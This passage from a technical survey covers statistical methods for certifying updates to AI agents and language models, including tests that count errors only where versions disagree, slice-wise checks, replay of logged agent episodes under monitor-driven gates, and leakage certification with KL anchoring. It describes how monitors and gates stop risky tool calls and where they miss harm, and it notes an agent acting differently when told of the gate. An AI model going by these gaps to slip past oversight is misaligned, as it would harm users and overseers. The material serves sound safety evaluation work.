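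Another approach is to accept a weaker guarantee. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) presents TRUST, which limits the expected share of approved updates that are unacceptably worse than the version they replace. Each approval increases the error allowance for later tests, because one mistake matters less among many good updates. A language model may also assign more of this allowance to candidates that look promising. The guarantee holds even if the model's guesses are poor, as long as it makes them before the test.

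Gao and colleagues compared five approval rules over 30 rounds on question-answering and programming tasks. When the agent adopted every update with a higher validation score, 45.6% of the adopted updates brought no improvement, compared with 2.8% under TRUST. Average final gains were similar, at 23.6 percentage points under the first rule and 24.8 under TRUST. Two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine supported the objection, since one approved no updates and the other approved three across all runs. Both had only 200 validation examples, far fewer than the method needs to detect small gains.

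TRUST's settings in these experiments would be too loose for the shop. They allowed an expected 30% of approved updates to be unacceptable, and an update counted as unacceptable only if it lost at least ten percentage points. One approved update could therefore raise the shop's failure rate from 1% to nearly 11% without counting as a mistake. TRUST also reuses its validation examples and corrects for the reuse with a number that its designers cannot yet estimate from data.

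### Using one set of test cases many times

Developers often reuse test cases because new ones are expensive. If the agent sees its scores on the reused cases, its later candidates can score higher by fitting those cases. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* proposes REUSE, under which the agent sees only which candidate won, if any.

This restriction makes it possible to count everything the agent could have learned from the test set. If the agent offers *K* candidates per round and has had *p* approvals before round *t*, there are C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*ᵖ possible histories, where C counts the ways to choose the rounds in which the approvals happened. REUSE divides the total budget α among all of them, so each comparison may use

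δ = α / [*t*(*t* + 1) (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) C(*t* − 1, *p*) *K*ᵖ⁺¹]

With a 5% budget and eight candidates per round, a comparison in the first round may use 0.16%. In the tenth round, after two approvals, it may use about two billionths. But the smallest improvement that REUSE can reliably detect depends only on the square root of the logarithm of this number:

√(2*d* ln(2/δ) / *n*)

where *d* is the disagreement rate and *n* the number of test cases. With 2,000 cases and 10% disagreement, it rises from 2.7 to 4.5 percentage points. With probability of at least 95%, every update that REUSE approves is then a real improvement on the population from which the cases came.

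In the experiment, a language model spent 200 rounds adjusting a program that predicts forest cover. Over 30 runs with 2,000 test cases, always taking the best-scoring candidate resulted in about 390 approved updates, 75 of which were false improvements. REUSE approved about 96 updates, none of them false improvements. Both methods improved the program by about seven percentage points. Splitting the budget evenly over every possible comparison also avoided false improvements, but gained only 2.4 points. The experiment covers a single prediction task, and nobody has yet shown the same result for an agent that uses tools.

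### SEA, a complete agent built around such tests

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, from a team at JPMorgan Chase, describes a system called SEA. The underlying model stays fixed, and the agent can change only the prompts, tools and code around it and a small component that chooses among written strategies. Each proposed change must pass a test, and the system records the decision and the error budget used in a permanent log.

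SEA takes its statistical guarantees from published work that assumes the agent does not influence the data used to judge it. The paper leaves open whether those guarantees hold when the agent does influence that data. On 52 software tasks, the full system solved 28 instead of 24 with one strong model and 34 instead of 29 with another. These are single runs, and gains this small could be partly chance. The live runs left out the test for changes to prompts and tools because it took too long, so they provide no evidence that this test works.

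### Task scores and safety

The experiments with all four methods measured how well the agent did its work but not its safety, which *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* leaves for future research. An update can improve one and damage the other. AFlow chose its workflow for its coding score, so if the gain was real, even a flawless test of coding scores would have approved the workflow despite the loss of refusals. To protect its customers, the shop would have to score safety failures, as in the calculation above, and use a judge that does not favour some candidates over others.

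Dormant skills are a problem even then. Suppose one request in a thousand triggers a harmful skill, and the agent does harm each time. Its overall failure rate is 0.1%, the same as the good candidate's in the table, so it has a 46% chance of passing the tenth test. The shop is more likely to find the skill if it reads the library and writes test requests for each entry.

The approval also covers only the frozen version the shop tested. An agent that keeps writing to its memory becomes a new candidate with every entry. Mao and colleagues' agents could revise their skills six times in 18 tasks. Under the shop's error budget, approving those six revisions would take about 3,300 clean trials.

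## Testing an update only where the old and new versions disagree

Much of the work in those thousands of trials is people judging whether each outcome was a failure. They can skip most of it if an update leaves most decisions unchanged. The carry-over inequality implies that new failures can occur only where the incumbent and the candidate disagree, and software can find those inputs without human help. Balachandran uses this fact in a testing procedure called DISCERN, in which people provide *labels* (the correct answers) only for inputs where the two versions differ.

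### DISCERN's two stages

The developer first chooses a tolerance, such as a one-percentage-point rise in the error rate, and an allowed probability of a wrong verdict, such as 5%. DISCERN then runs the old and new versions on the same live traffic.

In the first stage, software counts disagreements between the old and new versions and keeps a confidence sequence for the disagreement rate. DISCERN certifies the update once the upper bound on that rate falls below the 1% tolerance, before any labelling.

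If the versions disagree too often for people to label every disagreement, they label a random sample. Each label shows whether the candidate introduced an error, corrected one, or gave a different wrong answer. Inputs where the versions agree count as no change and need no label. If people label one disagreement in four, each labelled one counts four times, so the average over all traffic estimates the change in the error rate. DISCERN certifies the update when the upper bound on this change falls below the tolerance, and raises an alarm when the lower bound rises above zero.

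An automated judge can direct human labelers to suspicious disagreements. A bad judge wastes labels but doesn't invalidate the result, because the weights correct for how often DISCERN samples each kind of disagreement. But if the developer chooses inputs based on how they turned out, for example by labeling the ones users complained about, the estimate is biased and the guarantee no longer holds.

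DISCERN measures the net change in errors. If a candidate gets 2% of decisions wrong that the old version got right, and corrects another 2%, the net change is zero. DISCERN can then certify the candidate, even though the rate of new failures in the carry-over inequality is 2% and the failures now affect different customers.

### Why the number of labels depends on a squared ratio

Suppose the two versions disagree on 4% of inputs and the tolerance is 1%. If the candidate is no worse, it might be right in half of the disagreements and wrong in the other half. If it is a full point worse, its losses exceed its wins by a quarter of the disagreements (1% out of 4%), so it loses 62.5% of them and wins 37.5%. The labels have to distinguish these two cases, which is like telling a biased coin from a fair one. The number of tosses this takes grows with the inverse square of the bias. With ρ for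 the disagreement rate and ε for the tolerance, the number of labels therefore grows as

(ρ / ε)² = (4% / 1%)² = 16

This figure is relative, not a count of labels, because it leaves out constants. It is 4 at 2% disagreement, 64 at 8% and 900 at 30%, so the method suits small updates better than updates meant to change many decisions. At 4% disagreement, if people labelled randomly chosen traffic instead, only one label in 25 would fall on a disagreement, and the figure would rise from 16 to 25 × 16 = 400. Balachandran proves that no procedure with the same guarantee can improve on the squared ratio by more than constants and logarithmic factors.

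In the experiments at a 1% tolerance, the number of labels rose in direct proportion to the disagreement rate, not to its square. It was about 20,000 times the rate, or roughly 800 labels at 4% disagreement. Tightening the tolerance from 2% to 1% raised the median from 600 to 1,015 labels instead of quadrupling it. At these disagreement rates, the confidence sequence needs a lot of traffic before its bound is narrow enough, and the amount hardly depends on how often the versions disagree.

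### What DISCERN saved, and on which updates

At a 1% tolerance, 56% of 1,672 tests of harmless updates needed no labels, and 90% needed no more than 188. In the 163 tests where the versions disagreed on more than 1% of inputs, the median was 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labelling traffic uniformly. The median of 327 does not cover all of the 44% of tests that needed labels, because some of those had less disagreement.

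Balachandran also injected regressions that lowered accuracy by at least two points. DISCERN raised an alarm within 5,000 inputs in 651 of 660 such tests, after a median of 964 inputs. At 1,000 requests a day, it would typically detect such a regression within a day. It raised no alarms in 2,406 tests where the new version was no worse than the old one.

The main experiments used 715 pairs of small classifiers. Each classifier took its input from a fixed pretrained model for text, documents or images, such as RoBERTa, ResNet-18 or CLIP. The updates were:

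- harmless: retraining with a new random seed, retraining on 90% of the data, changing a training setting, storing the weights at 8-bit or 4-bit precision, refitting on noisy inputs, and refitting on 65% of the input features
- harmful: corrupting 10% or 30% of the training labels, corrupting 40% of the labels in a fifth of the classes, and compressing the weights by halving their rank

Halving the rank caused 15% disagreement and lowered accuracy by 14 points at the median, though it might look as safe to an engineer as lowering precision.

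The 56% depends heavily on this choice of updates. The harmless ones had median disagreement rates between zero and about 0.3%, and retraining a small classifier with a new seed usually reproduced its decisions exactly. Fine-tuned language models vary much more. Fraser and colleagues found that changing the seed moved a safety score by nine points. Balachandran also tested 70 LoRA updates of Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters. These models classified sentiment or news topics, and the old and new versions disagreed on up to 31% of inputs. Some routine retraining runs made the models worse, and DISCERN raised an alarm. It caught about 92% of the injected regressions of two points or more.

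None of the experiments involved an agent, a prompt edit or a new tool. If an agent disagrees with itself 18% of the time, the first stage cannot certify even the unchanged agent at a 1% tolerance, and the relative cost of labelling is already 18² = 324. Running a second agent on live traffic is riskier than running a second classifier, because both agents might change the same customer's address.

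### Groups of inputs that an average hides

Suppose the old version of the shop's agent fails on 1% of requests in every language, and 5% of the shop's customers write in Polish. The new version fails on 15% of the Polish requests but only 0.2% of the others. Its overall failure rate is 0.94%, slightly lower than the old version's, but customers who write in Polish would see fifteen times as many failures.

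To prevent this, *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) divides the inputs into *slices* before testing. A candidate is released only if there is positive evidence, on every slice, that it is not worse than the incumbent by more than a tolerance. Many developers might instead release a candidate unless a test detects harm. That rule is easier to pass when the data are poor, because a small or noisy sample rarely gives a conclusive result.

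Zhang and colleagues compared the two rules in a simulation with 32 slices and 512 examples per slice. The candidate was worse than the incumbent by slightly more than the tolerance on one slice and better on all the others. It passed the "no detected harm" rule in 99.7% of trials and the rule requiring positive evidence in 2.6%. The stricter rule can use the full 5% error allowance on every slice, because a harmful candidate can't be released unless it passes on the slice it harms. Adding slices makes it harder for a good candidate to pass, since it must pass on all of them.

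Repeated attempts must share one error allowance here too. With 100 harmful candidates, at least one passed in 97.5% of trials when each was tested with the full allowance, and in 3.0% when they shared it. A developer who repairs a rejected candidate therefore needs fresh test data or a retesting plan set in advance.

If a candidate fails, the procedure returns the incumbent unchanged. This meets the requirement without any test because the incumbent cannot be worse than itself. The shop can therefore refuse an update without interrupting its service. Refusal is less attractive if the update was meant to fix a serious fault in the incumbent.

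In experiments with real models, Zhang and colleagues trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and tested the updates with 35 to 37 examples per digit and a tolerance of three points. The procedure kept the incumbent every time because it had too little data. With 36 examples, the test's margin of error is about 41 points, so even with the tolerance, a candidate would have had to beat the incumbent by 38 points on every digit. That was impossible because the incumbent was already about 95% accurate. A candidate that matched the incumbent in the sample would have needed about 6,700 examples per digit to pass. The team has no results for language models.

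DISCERN can share one error budget among many updates. This limits the chance of a wrong verdict, but it doesn't stop small losses within the tolerance from adding up. As one remedy, Zhang and colleagues mention comparing every release with the same fixed version.

Developers must also know which slices to check. In ordinary software, they can rerun the tests that use the changed code, but *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) points out that developers cannot tell directly from a change to an agent which test questions it affects. In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) automatically group test cases using records of how an agent worked on software problems. After a change to the prompt or the model, they run a few cases from each group and rank the groups by how likely they are to have become worse. This ranking found affected groups better than a random order did. It helps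 a developer decide where to look first, but it does not establish that the groups she leaves untested are unaffected.

### Replaying an agent's recorded episodes

A developer can use logs of an agent's past episodes to study an update without letting the new version act on anything. *Chronicle* (2026) explains that rerunning the old requests is unreliable, partly because tools may read data that has since changed. It instead runs new code at chosen points and takes everything else from the record.

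Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, work out how much one can learn about an update from a log. Their main example is a *gate*, a rule outside the model that decides what happens to each tool call. A second model, the monitor, gives the call a risk score, and the gate can let the call through, end the episode, or refuse the call and let the agent try again. To test a new gate, software applies it to the recorded calls until the new gate's decision first differs from the recorded one.

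Suppose the shop's current gate lets every call through, and its log contains this episode, with scores from an example by Zhao and colleagues:

| Call | Risk score |
|---|---|
| 1. Read the order | 0.10 |
| 2. Look up the customer's record | 0.20 |
| 3. Change the delivery address | 0.97 |
| 4. Send a confirmation | 0.30 |

A new gate that ends episodes at scores above 0.99 would never have acted here, so the old and new systems agree throughout and the recorded outcome holds for both.

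If the new gate ends episodes at scores above 0.94, the episode stops before the third call. The log covers everything up to that point, and the agent does nothing afterwards. No recorded episode contains a stop, so the shop only has to state how it values one. It might count the task as failed, include any harm already done, and assume no later harm.

If a gate refuses calls above 0.94 but allows another try, the episode continues after the refusal. The agent then reads a refusal that isn't in the log. It might check the customer's identity, give up, or find another way to change the address. The shop can't tell from the log which it would do, so it needs similar recorded cases or new runs. Without either, it has to allow for both the best and the worst outcome.

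Even for a stop, the log must record when harm occurred. The gate acted too late if the harm was opening the wrong customer's record at the second call, but it prevented the harm if that was the address change. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on an agent that runs computer commands, a log with this timing supported an upper limit of 6.4% on the rate of harmful episodes, compared with 15.9% without the timing.

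The value declared for a stopped episode can also decide the result. In another log, the harm rate in replay was 3.9%, but the gate had stopped 37.2% of episodes before any harm. If a fraction *p* of those stopped episodes later led to harm, perhaps because the user tried again elsewhere, the rate would be 3.9% + 37.2% × *p*, which exceeds 10% when *p* is above about 16%.

### New runs for the episodes that continue

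Zhao and colleagues tested two gates that allow retries on a log of 7,200 episodes. They would approve a gate only if the harm rate was at most 25% and task success was at least 37%, each with 95% confidence. From the log alone, they could only narrow the harm rate to between 24.4% and 34.5% for one gate and between 10.0% and 45.1% for the other, so they could not decide on either gate.

The team had saved the state of the computer before each risky call. It restored the states at which each gate would first have refused a call, and ran the agent from there. This gave harm rates of 27.9% for the first gate and 15.8% for the second. Live tests gave 28.8% and 16.5%. Both methods led to rejecting the first gate and approving the second. Assuming that every refusal ended the run would have put the first gate's harm rate at about 24.5%, just low enough to approve it by mistake.

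The new runs used 15% as many agent calls as the live tests, or 66% if the calls that produced the original log are included. The method therefore needs far fewer calls only when a company already has suitable logs and saved states.

Replay also assumes that nothing else changes and that the agent has no information about the new gate. A gate ended 45% of episodes when the team announced it in the prompt, compared with 38% when the team didn't.

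The method is much less useful for changes to the model. A new model reproduced none of 99 recorded episodes, even with the same inputs and random seeds, while the old model reproduced all 99. Every episode under the new model was therefore a continuing one, and none could be settled from the old log. The method may be little better for prompt edits, because they change the text the model reads at every step, but the team did not test any. All the evidence comes from agents built on Qwen models with 14 or 27 billion parameters, working in a command-line sandbox or a simulated airline.

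### Adding a tool that the old traffic never needed

Suppose the shop adds its refund tool and compares the two versions on 3,000 old requests, none of which involves a refund. If the versions agree on all of them, a DISCERN-type test would certify the update without any labels. That result is correct for the old traffic. But if 5% of customers ask for refunds after the launch, and the agent pays the wrong amount or the wrong person in one of five cases, the failure rate rises by one percentage point.

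Running both versions on live traffic before the launch has the same weakness, because customers do not yet know about refunds. DISCERN can adapt to changing traffic by restarting its calculation every 2,000 inputs. Under sudden artificial changes, this reduced the share of cases in which its bounds missed the true value from 15.6% to 6.5%. But restarting does not help when the traffic contains no refund requests yet.

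Replay at least reveals the gap. Zhao and colleagues let a log replace new runs only if every input that the update gives the unchanged parts of the system could already have occurred in the old system. A refund confirmation fails this condition, and so does the new tool's description if the model reads it. Episodes that use the tool are therefore continuing ones, and the shop needs new runs with a simulated payment system. This is an inference from the method's conditions, since nobody has tested the method on a tool addition.

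If the shop makes refund requests a separate slice, the candidate cannot pass because that slice contains no examples, so the incumbent stays in use. But somebody must first think to create the slice. A measure of test coverage that includes tools, such as the one Bhardwaj proposes, could help them identify it.

Comparing the two versions does not reduce the number of refunds that people have to label. The old version cannot pay refunds, so the versions disagree every time the new version pays one, and people have to judge each payment as they would for a completely new agent.

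Zhao and colleagues advise companies to record logs under the most permissive gate that is still safe, because a strict system's logs cannot show what a looser one would do. For the same reason, the shop could first attach a dummy refund tool that records proposed payments without making them. The shop would then see when the agent tries to pay refunds on current traffic, but it would still have to write examples of the requests that customers will make only once refunds are available.

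## Certifying that a training update changed only what was declared

Developers usually train a new version because they want some decisions to change. DISCERN can certify an update without labels only if the two versions seldom disagree on any traffic, so an update that does its job may fail for that reason alone. Usama and Qadir test something narrower, also without labels: whether the update changed decisions only where the developer meant it to. (Some regulators already accept changes that a company declares in advance.)

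### The declared region and leakage

Before training, the developer writes down the region of inputs where the update may change decisions, such as all medical questions. Usama and Qadir call this a *declared change envelope*. It can be a rule, a description that a fixed language model applies to each input, or a score with a cut-off. The developer then publishes a *hash* of this declaration, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the text, so she cannot later redraw the region to fit whatever the update changed.

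*Leakage* is the share of inputs outside the region on which the candidate decides differently from the incumbent. If the region holds a share *m* of the traffic, the update changes a share *c* of the decisions inside it, and leakage is λ, then the total disagreement rate is

φ = *m* × *c* + (1 − *m*) × λ

In one experiment, the team taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a company policy of filing science and technology news under business. The declared region was the classification of news by topic, which made up 8.9% of the test traffic, and the update changed 23.7% of the decisions there. Those changes alone make the two versions disagree on 0.089 × 0.237, or about 2.1%, of all inputs, so a test that limits total disagreement to 1% or 2% would reject the update even if nothing leaked. The update also changed 21.8% of decisions outside the region, which adds 0.911 × 0.218, or about 19.9%. Only about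 a tenth of the 22% of decisions that changed were inside the region.

A developer could avoid any leakage by declaring a region that covers all traffic, but the certificate would then be meaningless. Usama and Qadir therefore report the size of the region with every result.

To certify an update, software runs both versions on the same traffic, discards the inputs inside the region, and computes a confidence sequence for the leakage, which is the rate of changed decisions among the remaining inputs. If it finds no changes, it can certify leakage of at most 2% after 451 inputs. A developer who fixes the 2% limit in advance can use a betting test against that limit alone, which needs 172 inputs. Any valid test needs at least about 149. In a simulation, rechecking an ordinary 95% bound every five inputs wrongly certified 33% of updates whose leakage was exactly 2%, compared with 0.05% for the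 confidence sequence.

### How much ordinary updates leak

The test traffic was 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains, including medicine, law, science and news. A model's decision was the answer letter it gave the highest probability. Usama and Qadir reserved 30% of the questions for use during training and tested on the rest, half of which they kept for a final check.

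They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Most experiments used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the Llama model, and "Qwen" and "Llama" below refer to these two unless a size is given. Besides the news policy update, they tested a medical update and a legal update, each trained on 2,000 exam-style questions, and an update that replaced 400 true facts with false ones. The table shows one LoRA run each for the news policy, medical and legal updates.

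| Model | Update | Traffic in the region | Decisions changed inside | Leakage | Share of all changes that fell inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Medical | 18.4% | 22.1% | 9.9% | 33.5% |
| Qwen | Legal | 11.1% | 24.2% | 9.5% | 24.0% |
| Qwen | News policy | 8.9% | 23.7% | 21.8% | 9.7% |
| Llama | Medical | 18.4% | 23.8% | 15.9% | 25.2% |
| Llama | Legal | 11.1% | 35.9% | 15.6% | 22.3% |
| Llama | News policy | 8.9% | 25.4% | 30.5% | 7.6% |

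Across two random seeds, only about 7% to 36% of the changes from these updates fell inside the declared region. Noise explains little of the change outside it, because rerunning the unchanged models in different batches altered only 0.7% of Qwen's decisions and just under 1% of Llama's.

Accuracy scores would not have revealed the problem in the medical and legal updates. Qwen's medical update raised accuracy outside the region by 1.1 points, but 7.7% of decisions there switched between right and wrong. This means about 4.4% became right and 3.3% became wrong. Another 2.2% changed from one wrong answer to another. In ten published fine-tuned models from other developers, 6% to 14% of decisions likewise changed, while accuracy moved by at most 1.7 points.

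The news policy leaked so much partly because its training data always listed business as option C and science as option D, and the model learned a preference for the letter C. More than 80% of its changed decisions outside the region went to C, and none went to D. When Usama and Qadir shuffled the options during training, the model still learned the policy, but leakage fell from 21.8% to 7.9% on Qwen and from 30.5% to 11.4% on Llama. A developer who had checked only news classification would not have noticed the preference for C.

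A description of an update's purpose is a poor guide to which decisions will change outside the declared region (leakage). When a language model scored how well each question fitted the update's stated scope, the scores were about as good as chance at predicting which decisions changed. A short trial run of the same training predicted this far better in most cases. But a developer would have had to declare 19% to 40% of all traffic to reduce leakage to 5% by enlarging the region.

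### Why some updates leak more than others

Updates mostly overturn close decisions. If the incumbent gives one answer 60% and another 40%, a small shift can reverse its choice, whereas a 95% to 5% lead takes a large one. Usama and Qadir measure the shift with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which compares the incumbent's probabilities *p*₀ with the candidate's probabilities *p*₁:

KL = Σ *p*₀ ln(*p*₀ / *p*₁)

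The sum runs over the possible answers. If *g* is the incumbent's lead, meaning the gap between its two most likely answers, a decision can change only if

KL ≥ *g*² / 2

For the 60–40 decision this minimum is 0.02, and for the 95–5 decision it is 0.405, about twenty times as much.

Across 256 trained variants, the average divergence outside the region had a rank correlation of 0.94 with leakage. Some of this correlation is expected, since both figures come from the same probabilities on the same questions. More usefully, a developer can calculate the divergence in advance on questions she has set aside, and that figure still had a correlation of 0.92 with leakage in the later test. She can also calculate the share of questions on which the divergence exceeds *g*²/2. Of the 99 variants for which this share was below 10%, 93 leaked less than 5%. The average is less reliable for small differences,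 because variants with an average divergence between 0.01 and 0.03 leaked anywhere from 1.4% to 5.2%.

Research on *forgetting*, the loss of earlier abilities during training, is mixed on how closely it follows divergence. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that forgetting depends on the divergence measured on the new task, and that reinforcement learning forgets less because it tends to reach solutions close to the original model. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and losses on other tasks, and cases where larger divergence did not bring more forgetting. It is not surprising that divergence correlates less with forgetting than with leakage, because forgetting is a net loss of performance, in which gains can cancel losses, while leakage counts every changed decision.

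Where a developer restrains the divergence matters for limiting leakage. When Usama and Qadir penalised it strongly on the training questions, the news policy became certifiable on Qwen, but the penalty almost erased the policy, cutting the share of science articles that the update moved to business from 83 percentage points to 2.4. Training more gently did not solve the problem either. Across nine combinations of learning rate and training length, leakage for Qwen's news policy never fell below 12.1%. Applying only a quarter of the trained change reduced leakage to 4.4%, but the model then refiled fewer than half as many articles.

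### Anchoring the candidate to the incumbent

The remedy that worked was to penalise divergence on ordinary questions outside the region. At each training step, the software takes a batch of examples of the new task and a batch of *anchor* questions from earlier traffic. It compares the candidate's answer probabilities on the anchors with the incumbent's, and training minimises

task loss + β × average KL on the anchors

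where β sets the strength of the penalty. The anchors need no correct answers because the incumbent's own probabilities serve as the target. Developers already used such penalties to stop models from changing unnecessarily, and Usama and Qadir tested whether they make certification possible.

With β = 10, leakage of the news policy fell from 21.8% to 1.1% on Qwen and from 30.5% to 2.0% on Llama, and the policy itself remained almost intact. Without anchoring, none of the LoRA updates could be certified at even a 5% leakage limit. With anchoring, the medical, legal and policy updates were all certified at that limit on both models, after 200 to 1,750 unlabelled inputs. When the team retrained these updates with two new seeds, they were certified again on the held-out questions, though Llama's medical update needed the stronger penalty.

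The anchor questions must have the same format as the traffic the developer wants to protect. Multiple-choice questions from other collections worked nearly as well as questions from the test pool, but a penalty on general chat text barely reduced leakage. Their subject can matter too. Llama's medical update leaked 5.5% on general-knowledge questions when the anchors included no such questions, and 2.9% when they included some.

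Anchoring can weaken the intended improvement when that improvement is small. On all 6,277 medical questions, Qwen gained 2.8 points without anchoring and 1.5 to 2.2 with it. Llama showed no measurable loss. Anchoring also suppresses useful side effects, such as the 1.1-point gain outside the region from Qwen's medical update, because the penalty pulls every decision towards the incumbent's. Full fine-tuning with 64 anchors per step took more than 20 minutes instead of less than three.

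A developer could avoid leakage without anchoring by keeping both models and sending the new one only the requests inside the region. Usama and Qadir calculated that this would lose 10% to 25% of the intended change, because the language model that sorted the requests recognised only 63% to 77% of those that belonged in the region. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) instead describes a method that looks for the training examples that help most with the new task while keeping estimated drift on other inputs within a set limit.

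### Comparing training methods

Usama and Qadir repeated the medical and policy updates with other training methods. *Full fine-tuning* adjusts every weight. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the model to make one answer more likely relative to another. Their main form of reinforcement learning, GRPO, samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Each table cell gives leakage first without anchoring, then with it.

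| Training method | Qwen, medical | Llama, medical | Qwen, policy | Llama, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 9.9% → 1.4% | 15.9% → 2.5% | 21.8% → 1.1% | 30.5% → 2.0% |
| Full fine-tuning, low learning rate | 6.1% → 1.7% | 12.8% → 2.8% | 15.4% → 1.6% | 22.7% → 2.9% |
| Full fine-tuning, ten times that rate | 12.7% → 12.2% | 24.1% → 16.7% | 38.3% → 14.4% | 71.0% → 20.2% |
| DPO | 9.0% → 2.7% | 17.4% → 4.4% | 34.1% → 1.4% | not tested |
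| GRPO | 5.0% → 2.2% | 13.8% → 4.3% | 19.7% → 1.5% | 27.3% → 2.0% |

Every update that leaked less than 3% with anchoring was certified at the 5% limit. For full fine-tuning, the learning rate mattered more than anchoring. At the higher rate, the penalty never reduced divergence on the anchors enough, and without anchoring the medical update even lowered medical accuracy, by 2.2 points on Qwen and 5.3 on Llama.

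GRPO leaked less than LoRA in all eight matched comparisons without anchoring, but its results varied widely with the random seed. Qwen's policy update leaked 19.7% with one seed and 8.6% with another.

In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) also found that reinforcement learning changed safety and related behaviour less than ordinary fine-tuning did. They trained four small Qwen and Llama models on mathematics or programming and scored them on 15 aspects of alignment, including refusals, truthfulness and bias. Fine-tuning moved the scores by 4.96 percentage points on average, and reinforcement learning by 1.53. Under fine-tuning, about as many scores improved as got worse. In a separate comparison on two of the models, penalising divergence from the original model cut the average change from 4.68 to 2.29 points, but also reduced some of the improvements.

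The reinforcement learning in that study rewarded answers that a program could check. Usama and Qadir tried the same kind of training on school mathematics problems. Leakage was low enough to certify without anchoring on multiple-choice questions, but not on questions that the model answered in its own words. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, leakage was 3.4% on multiple-choice questions, but 36.3% of its short factual answers changed in substance, about six times the share that changed when the team reran the unchanged model. Adding anchors in the same short-answer format reduced the share of changed answers to 12.3%, with no loss in mathematics performance.

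### Where the model families differ

Some of these decisions were close, as the medical update by GRPO shows. With anchoring, Qwen leaked 2.2% and certified after 800 inputs. Llama leaked 4.3% and did not certify. On the held-out questions it leaked 4.3% again, with an upper bound of 5.3%, just over the 5% limit. Llama's true leakage may still be below 5%, but the test had too little data to confirm it. A second Llama run with a different seed leaked 3.8% and did certify, after 5,375 inputs. Llama seems to leak more than Qwen, but whether it certified on this update depended on the seed.

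Whether an update was certified also had little relation to whether it was useful. On the held-out questions, the certified Qwen update produced no measurable gain in medical accuracy (−0.1 points, 95% interval −1.1 to +0.9), while the uncertified Llama update improved it by 1.8 points.

Mistral is a clearer exception. With anchoring at the usual settings, its medical update leaked 10.9% and its policy update 9.5%. A lower learning rate reduced these to 6.6% and 4.2%, but when the team replayed the test questions in random orders, no version certified 5% in most of them. The policy update passed in the order the team had fixed beforehand but in only one of 20 random orders, so its pass in the fixed order is weak evidence.

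Knowledge editors, which insert new facts by directly rewriting chosen weights, also gave different results on the two main models. Two of them, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, leaked 2.4% and 3.6% on Qwen and passed certification without anchoring. On Llama they leaked between 7.7% and 18.2%.

Model size affected leakage less than model family did. Without anchoring, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen leaked about 7% on the medical update and 14% to 15% on the policy update. With anchoring, both updates leaked less than 3% and passed certification. All of these models date from 2024, and none of the runs involved the long post-training that companies now give their leading models.

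### A sequence of four updates

Small leaks can add up when a developer keeps updating. Suppose the first and last models in a series decide differently on an input that lies outside every declared region. Then at least one update must have changed that decision, and it counted as leakage at that step. The total drift outside all the regions is therefore no larger than the sum of the steps:

drift ≤ ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_T

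where ℓ is the share of all traffic on which a step leaked.

Usama and Qadir applied the medical, legal, policy and fact-editing updates one after another, mixing true facts into the fact-editing update. Drift reached 19.0% on Qwen and 41.1% on Llama without anchoring, compared with 4.3% and 5.8% with it. Adding up the certified bounds for each update gave totals of 12.0% and 17.6%, while comparing the final model directly with the original gave bounds of 5.2% and 6.8%. A developer who still has the original model can therefore get a much tighter bound with one extra comparison. Usama and Qadir did not repeat the sequences on the held-out questions.

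If each update may leak up to 5%, the sum of these limits reaches 100% after about 20 updates and becomes useless. The protected area also shrinks, because a certificate for the whole series excludes every region that any update declared. After four updates, these regions covered about 41% of the test traffic.

All four steps used the same test questions. The bound permits this only because no result on those questions influenced which model the team trained or adopted next.

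### From unchanged decisions to safety

Leakage measures change rather than harm, so, like the disagreement rate, it sets only an upper limit on new failures, in this case outside the region. In Qwen's medical update, leakage was 9.9%, but only about 3.3% of decisions outside the region went from right to wrong. The certificate does not limit new failures inside the region, so the developer has to test the new behaviour there separately.

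A 5% limit is also too loose for the shop's original certificate. Suppose the shop trains its model to handle returns differently, returns make up 10% of requests, and a test certifies leakage of at most 5% on the rest. The old agent failed on at most 1% of all requests, so the new agent's failures outside the returns region could alone reach 1% + 0.9 × 5% = 5.5% of all requests. To keep that figure below 2%, the shop would need to certify leakage of at most about 1.1%, which is close to the noise that Usama and Qadir measured in unchanged models.

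An average can also hide a group of inputs on which the update changed most decisions. When the team trained the models only on false facts, they learned to avoid whatever answer the incumbent would have given. Qwen's accuracy outside the region fell to 7.6%, well below the 28.6% expected from guessing. Anchoring reduced leakage to 5.3%, just above the limit. But on questions about other subjects that resembled the edited facts, the anchored model still changed 89% of its decisions. These questions made up 3.6% of the test traffic, so the average mostly hid the change. If a developer thinks of such groups, she can declare them beforehand and certify each one, much as Zhang and colleagues do with slices.

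In the study's one direct check on safety, Usama and Qadir gave the models 720 unsafe requests before and after the medical LoRA update. The update changed 1.4% to 2.1% of refusal decisions, compared with 0.3% to 1.0% when they reran the unchanged models. Anchoring made no measurable difference. Qi and colleagues found a much larger effect after fine-tuning on everyday instructions. The medical update may have affected refusals so little because it trained the models only on the answer letter, so the result offers little reassurance about training on whole replies.

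### Written answers, chat and other kinds of update

The certificates still held when the models wrote out their answers to the multiple-choice questions. With anchoring, 1.6% to 3.4% of written answers changed, and five of the six LoRA updates were certified at the 5% limit. The sixth had an upper bound of 5.1%, but it passed the test designed for a limit fixed in advance.

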